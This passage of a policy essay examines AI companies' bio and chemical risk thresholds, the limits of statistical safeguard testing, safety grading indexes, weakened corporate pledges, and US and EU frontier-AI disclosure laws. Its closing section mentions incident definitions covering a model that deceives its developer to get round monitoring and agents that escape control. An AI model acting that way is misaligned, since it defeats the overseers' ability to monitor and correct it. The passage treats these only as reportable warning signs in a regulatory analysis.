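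Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model for 16 hours on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

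Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the company decides the improvement isn't enough. At some point a model, or a person who finds a way round its weaknesses, will make a sudden jump. Mowshowitz isn't convinced these tests would catch that jump in advance.

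That doubt seems justified, even though the judgement is probably right. Without a stated trigger, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applied its threshold consistently. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the same two thresholds, proposes adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. This would make gradual progress easier to see, though a sudden jump could still skip a level.

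Outsiders had raised similar concerns about the previous version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but notes that some of the main evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times more resources than the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic also disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological claims before release.

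The formula for clean records shows why the number of experts matters. If ten experts try to get dangerous help from a model and all fail, as many as 26% of similar experts could still succeed. This result is decent evidence that the model doesn't reliably replace rare talent, but very weak evidence that no skilled team could use it to make a new weapon.

### When a model has the ability

Anthropic makes two different safety claims about Claude. For new weapons, it argues that the model isn't capable enough. It already treats the model as capable when it comes to known weapons, so that argument depends on Fable's safeguards and on who gets access to Mythos.

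A company can show more easily that a model lacks an ability. A model's abilities are fairly stable while the model and its tools stay the same, so testers can look for the ability repeatedly. If skilled testers with good tools fall far short of a dangerous result, that margin can make up for some errors in the tests. The company doesn't need to estimate how many people will attack or how persistent they will be.

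A company that relies on safeguards has to show that they will hold against every attacker for as long as the model is available, including attackers who use methods nobody has invented yet. Even one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Testing can still be useful, because if 3,000 independent attacks of a given kind all fail, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such attacks succeed. But this result provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

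Records of real misuse have a similar gap, because a company can count only the attempts it notices. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (September 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons. This is evidence that the danger is real and that the company catches some misuse, but it doesn't show how much it misses. A company that caught nine attempts probably missed about one if its safeguards catch 90% of attempts, or about nine if they catch 50%.

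As models improve, companies are less able to make the easier claim, that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Companies will have to rely on safeguards for more kinds of harm as models become more capable.

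### The burden of proof

Some people who accept these limits think companies should follow the best available process until better evidence exists. Others think a company that can't show its risk is acceptable should not proceed.

Aviation chose to rely on process for software safety. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for airliner software that set no numerical requirement for software errors, explaining that methods for estimating their probability weren't reliable enough to use. The guidance relied on good practice and documentation instead. Other industries have the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

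Defenders of this approach can argue that demanding statistical proof would have kept software out of aircraft and forfeited its safety benefits. They can also point out that governments have to decide before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.

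Littlewood and Strigini argued that aviation regulators required a very low failure rate, accepted that nobody could prove it had been met, and then certified aircraft by another, insufficient method. In 2011 they called good practice a reasonable way to pursue good results, but found little hard evidence of how much it improves the chance of success.

Showing that risk is low enough is also harder for AI than the comparison with aviation suggests. Engineers can build trust in a product by changing its design in small steps and letting each version gather a track record before they release the next. Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and nobody can yet measure how far one model's record applies to its successor.

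Collman and colleagues put the burden on the companies, but the estimate of total risk they ask for is less demanding than statistical proof. They would accept a number that is partly a guess if the company showed its reasoning. They note that society used mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before the three-point seat belt, which did terrible harm, but that society could survive the mistake because car crashes were never going to end civilisation.

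The severity of the harm matters in this dispute. Suppose the best available evidence shows only that the yearly risk is below 1%. If the worst outcome is 50 deaths, the expected toll is at most half a death per year, which many people would accept for a useful technology. If the worst outcome kills all 8 billion people, the expected toll could be as high as 80 million deaths per year. Someone could therefore reasonably rely on process for smaller harms but demand much stronger evidence before accepting a risk of extinction.

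A strict demand for proof could block a safe technology indefinitely, because evidence that can't show the risk is below 1 in 100,000 usually can't show that it is above that either. And if one company stopped alone, the risks from its competitors would remain. The demand therefore makes more sense as a rule that governments apply to every company than as a criterion for grading one of them. Still, uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to go ahead when the harm would be irreversible.

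Littlewood and Strigini describe a third option, which is to set a weaker requirement openly, at least while a system is new. This replaces a technical claim that nobody can support with a political decision about how much risk to accept. A government could say, for example, that it will tolerate a 1% yearly risk from AI because companies can't demonstrate anything lower. Many people would find that figure appalling, but they could at least argue about it. Littlewood and Strigini warn against retreating instead into schemes that check compliance but give companies little reason to learn whether their practices work.

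A grader could also limit how much credit any safeguard gets. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s set such a limit for safety-critical software. Designers could never assume that the software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully they had built it, and had to get any further safety from separate systems. Suppose a grader similarly refused to credit an AI company's safeguards with stopping more than 90% of attackers. The invented company claimed 96%, which gave 20 expected deaths per year. At 90% the figure would be 50, twice the company's limit, and it would need a less dangerous model or protection that didn't depend on its own safeguards.

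## Do grades and disclosure laws raise safety or supply false assurance?

Grades and disclosure laws could be worthwhile if they make companies safer, even though nobody can yet show that catastrophic risk is low enough. Stelling and colleagues expect grades to help. A company with a poor public score has a reason to improve, especially if its reputation affects whom it can hire or how regulators treat it. Once one company has made a commitment, its competitors also can't easily claim that the commitment is impractical.

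Critics predict that companies will mostly improve their documents, because rewriting a policy takes much less work than strengthening a safeguard. The public would then trust the companies more without being any safer.

Outsiders could test these predictions by tracking companies that get bad grades. If the graders are right, such a company should later do better on measures that don't depend on its documents, such as how hard its models are to jailbreak. If the critics are right, its grade will rise but its models will be no harder to jailbreak than before.

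Stelling and colleagues support their claim about reputation with four works, none of which is about AI. Two are about attracting employees, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and one, presumably cited by mistake, is about contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers. Research on environmental ratings is more useful.

### Polluters with bad ratings

The rating agency KLD assessed companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In 2001 and 2003 it began rating many more companies, for reasons unrelated to how those companies behaved. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used this expansion as a natural experiment, comparing newly rated companies with unrated ones.

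In their working paper *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel tracked 653 companies' toxic emissions and penalties for breaking federal environmental rules from 1999 to 2004. KLD recorded up to seven environmental strengths and seven concerns for each company. The researchers counted a first rating as poor if it listed concerns but no strengths.

Poorly rated companies ended up with about 47% lower emissions than the trend among unrated companies would predict, and about 43% fewer penalties. The improvement was clear only among companies that had polluted more, relative to their sales, than was typical for their industry. These companies could probably cut emissions cheaply. Among cleaner companies, the researchers found no sign that a rating of any kind made a difference.

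This is good evidence that a bad rating can change what a company does. KLD produced neither of the outcome measures, and the comparison with unrated companies accounts for new technology or regulations that affected all companies. But the researchers had only two years of earlier data to check whether the groups had been on similar paths. Penalties had been falling faster at the companies KLD was about to rate, and the researchers had to drop seven outliers to make the trends match.

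KLD's list of concerns included substantial emissions and regulatory problems, so a company could improve its rating by polluting less, whereas an AI company can improve its SaferAI grade by editing its safety framework. If companies choose the easiest way to improve, the same pressure that cut pollution could produce longer policies.

Investors had also put more than $10 billion into funds that relied on KLD's ratings, and one pension fund sold over $50 million of Coca-Cola stock after KLD downgraded the company in 2006. AI safety grades don't yet seem to have that kind of influence on investors. Regulation may also encourage companies to improve, since those in highly regulated industries were more likely to do so, according to Boston College's summary of *How firms respond to being rated*.

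Other studies are less encouraging. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies reduced their giving after receiving a favourable rating for generosity. The researchers suspect that managers worried about looking careless with shareholders' money and didn't want the extra scrutiny. A high safety grade could have a similar effect on an AI company if its investors took the grade as a sign that competitors would move faster. *Board reform versus profits* argues that companies give governance ratings lower priority than their profit goals.

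### Longer frameworks and weaker promises

The AI companies with the worst grades have mostly not improved so far, although the pollution study suggests that they should improve most. Four companies had an overall D in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index. By summer 2026, Meta had risen to a D+ after publishing more detail on how it identifies risks, Z.ai had fallen to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek had fallen to an F. The institute added two indicators between the two editions, so small changes may not mean much.

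The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, sees more progress. He told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. More than half of the companies answered the latest survey, up from almost none at first. The increase shows that companies care about the index, but answering the survey is one of its 37 indicators, so a company can gain credit just by responding.

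A company can also respond to a bad grade by rejecting the standard. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

Meanwhile, several companies have made their promises weaker. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. Here are some of the changes, each of which lowered a score:

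| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster than 2020–2024 rates, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | The company may consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors |

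The new version of Google DeepMind's framework covered more risks, including manipulation, but it was also looser. xAI loosened its emergency plan too. In February 2025 it promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but by August it said only that it "may" do so.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The institute notes that these proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause.

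Graders hope that companies will copy each other's best commitments, but conditions like these could encourage them to lower their standards instead. If one company releases a model with weak filters, a second can argue that weakening its own filters would add little to the total risk, and a third can point to both. Stelling and colleagues warn about this effect, though they also report the industry's reply that a company with fixed standards could lose out to less careful competitors.

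Weakening a pledge didn't lower Anthropic's grades much, either. It kept its overall C+ and still had the best grade for its framework. It might have scored higher if it had kept its original pledge, but the index gave it no obvious reason to regret the change.

xAI is the clearest case of a broken promise. After xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, Fortune reported in July 2025 that a key safety report was missing. SaferAI then gave xAI's August framework 75% for external reporting on risks, equal to the highest mark any company received. That score may be correct under the rubric, which grades what a company promises, but it is exactly the kind of result that critics worry about.

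### Why this record can't isolate the effect of grading

We can't conclude that grading caused any of this. Chatterji and Toffel could compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, but graders cover nearly all of the leading AI companies, so there is no comparable ungraded group. Without grades, all four companies might have dropped their pledges sooner.

Over the same period, models became far more capable, competition intensified, and companies prepared for new laws in Europe and the United States. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines, so its grades may have contributed little even to the improvements.

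A policy's wording may also change without a matching change in practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public policy, or drop a commitment because it had learned the commitment was badly designed. Anthropic published long explanations when it removed its pause pledge. xAI and Google DeepMind didn't explain their changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were learning or backing away from their commitments.

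There is just as little evidence for the critics' other prediction, misplaced trust. Nobody seems to have measured whether grades make customers or officials trust AI companies more. A top grade of C+ is hardly reassuring, and Axios's headline on the July index was about companies retreating from their pledges.

Graders could run an experiment to test whether companies respond to grades. For example, SaferAI could randomly choose half of its 65 criteria, publish only those scores, and check a year later whether companies had improved more on the published half. To find out whether companies become safer, graders would also need repeated independent tests of the safeguards.

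### What the laws demand

Laws can require what grades only encourage, so it matters whether they demand a published process or adequate safeguards. Here is what the main laws and agreements require of large developers:

| Law or agreement | Main duties | Test of whether safeguards are enough |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | None |
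| New York, RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Have safety protocols and test for unreasonable risk | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| New York, RAISE Act, final version | Much the same as California, but describe the framework "in detail" | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the EU a framework; set criteria for acceptable risk | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |

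The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, such as setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors and protecting model weights. Another is reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before deciding to release a model. The company only has to describe how it approaches this review and then follow its description. The section doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be or how much risk may remain.

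The section would still have helped in a case like Grok 4. A large developer must now publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. It must also publish a justification within 30 days of any important change to its framework, which addresses part of SaferAI's complaint about unexplained revisions. But nobody has to approve the justification, so a company could still loosen a threshold after a model crossed it, as long as it published the change and a reason on time.

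New York originally went further. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version passed in June 2025 banned large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. An earlier New York State Senate text also called for protections to "appropriately reduce" the risk of theft or misuse leading to such harm. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the version the governor first signed still required safeguards against unreasonable risk before release.

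The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that version and replaced it with one close to California's, without the ban on unreasonable risk. New York can still bar a large developer from operating a model, but the stated ground is that the company hasn't filed a disclosure statement or paid its share of the state's costs. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they have to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

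The dropped ban came much closer to an adequacy test, because it would have let the state argue that a model was too dangerous even if its developer had followed every step of its own policy. But the ban set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk, and the evidence needed to estimate such risks is often missing. The standard still had meaning, since courts apply reasonable care to other dangerous activities.

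New York also dropped its bill's original requirement that large developers hire outside auditors. A California working group had recommended the same requirement, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that neither state adopted it.

Illinois will require large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids companies from making the auditors' payment depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification.

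The auditors report whether the company has substantially followed the law and how good its internal controls are, meaning its checks that staff follow the rules. They could well catch a company that promised a filter and left it switched off, but they wouldn't have to determine whether the filter was strong enough.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring that a framework be adequate to the risk. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge each model against them and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. This is a much stronger duty than describing a process, but each company chooses its own criteria, and signing the code is voluntary.

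### The cost of a precise promise

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. New York's law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Suppose two companies each have outsiders attack their filters for 200 hours before nine out of ten releases, and run out of time on the tenth. One company promises in its framework that outsiders "will spend at least 200 hours" on every release. The other writes that it "may involve outside testers as appropriate". If each company releases five models a year, the first will break its promise about once every two years, while the second would keep its promise even if it stopped testing altogether. The first company therefore risks a fine each time it falls short, even though its safeguards are the same as the second's and its framework is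 more useful.

SaferAI's rubric rewards the opposite choice, because "will" scores higher than "may". A company's lawyers and safety staff could therefore give contradictory advice about the same sentence, and the wording would depend on whether the company cared more about its grade or its legal exposure.

The ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect. California and New York prohibit companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rule is sensible, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to avoid any chance of breaking it by not publishing an estimate of its residual risk, which an adequacy test needs.

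New York's law also leaves companies some room in how it defines risk, because it covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that this wording lets companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. Those could include the unknown dangers that most worry Collman and colleagues.

It isn't clear how strong these incentives are. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, so the money alone is a weak reason either to keep a promise or to avoid making one. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may matter more. New York limits how vague a framework can be, because it requires detail and can fine a company for publishing a framework that doesn't comply. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their wording in 2025, before California's law took effect, so those changes aren't evidence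 that fines make frameworks vaguer.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying some of a framework's content themselves. If the law required every large developer to have outsiders attack its filters for 200 hours, a company would gain nothing by leaving the number out of its framework. Requiring a result would have the same effect. Under New York's abandoned ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, for example, vague wording in a framework would have been no defence.

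### Building a record for later rules

The best defence of disclosure laws is that governments can't write good rules about which safeguards are adequate until they know more. Supporters of SB 53 see it as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. On this view, a state should first make companies write down their thresholds, tests and failures, then use what it learns to decide which safeguards to require.

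The pollution research gives this argument some support. Chatterji and Toffel could test whether ratings worked only because federal law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. Those reports gave researchers a measure of results separate from KLD's ratings, even though they didn't set a limit on pollution. There is no equivalent measure for catastrophic risk from AI.

The new laws will give regulators some useful information. California receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and their agencies must publish yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029, that can recommend changes to the law. California's yearly review, described in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, is narrower.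 It considers whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", so it could change which companies the law covers, but it doesn't consider how safe they must be.

Graders won't see much of this record. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymous totals. Secrecy may encourage companies to report honestly, and some details could help attackers, but outsiders won't be able to check whether companies with better frameworks have fewer incidents.

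The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness. In New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a company's weights, the company might have nothing to report under either heading until someone was hurt. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, so companies will have to report some warning signs. But catastrophes are too rare for a state to set a required level of safety by counting them. It will need records of near misses, including stolen weights that haven't hurt anyone and agents that escape without causing injury.
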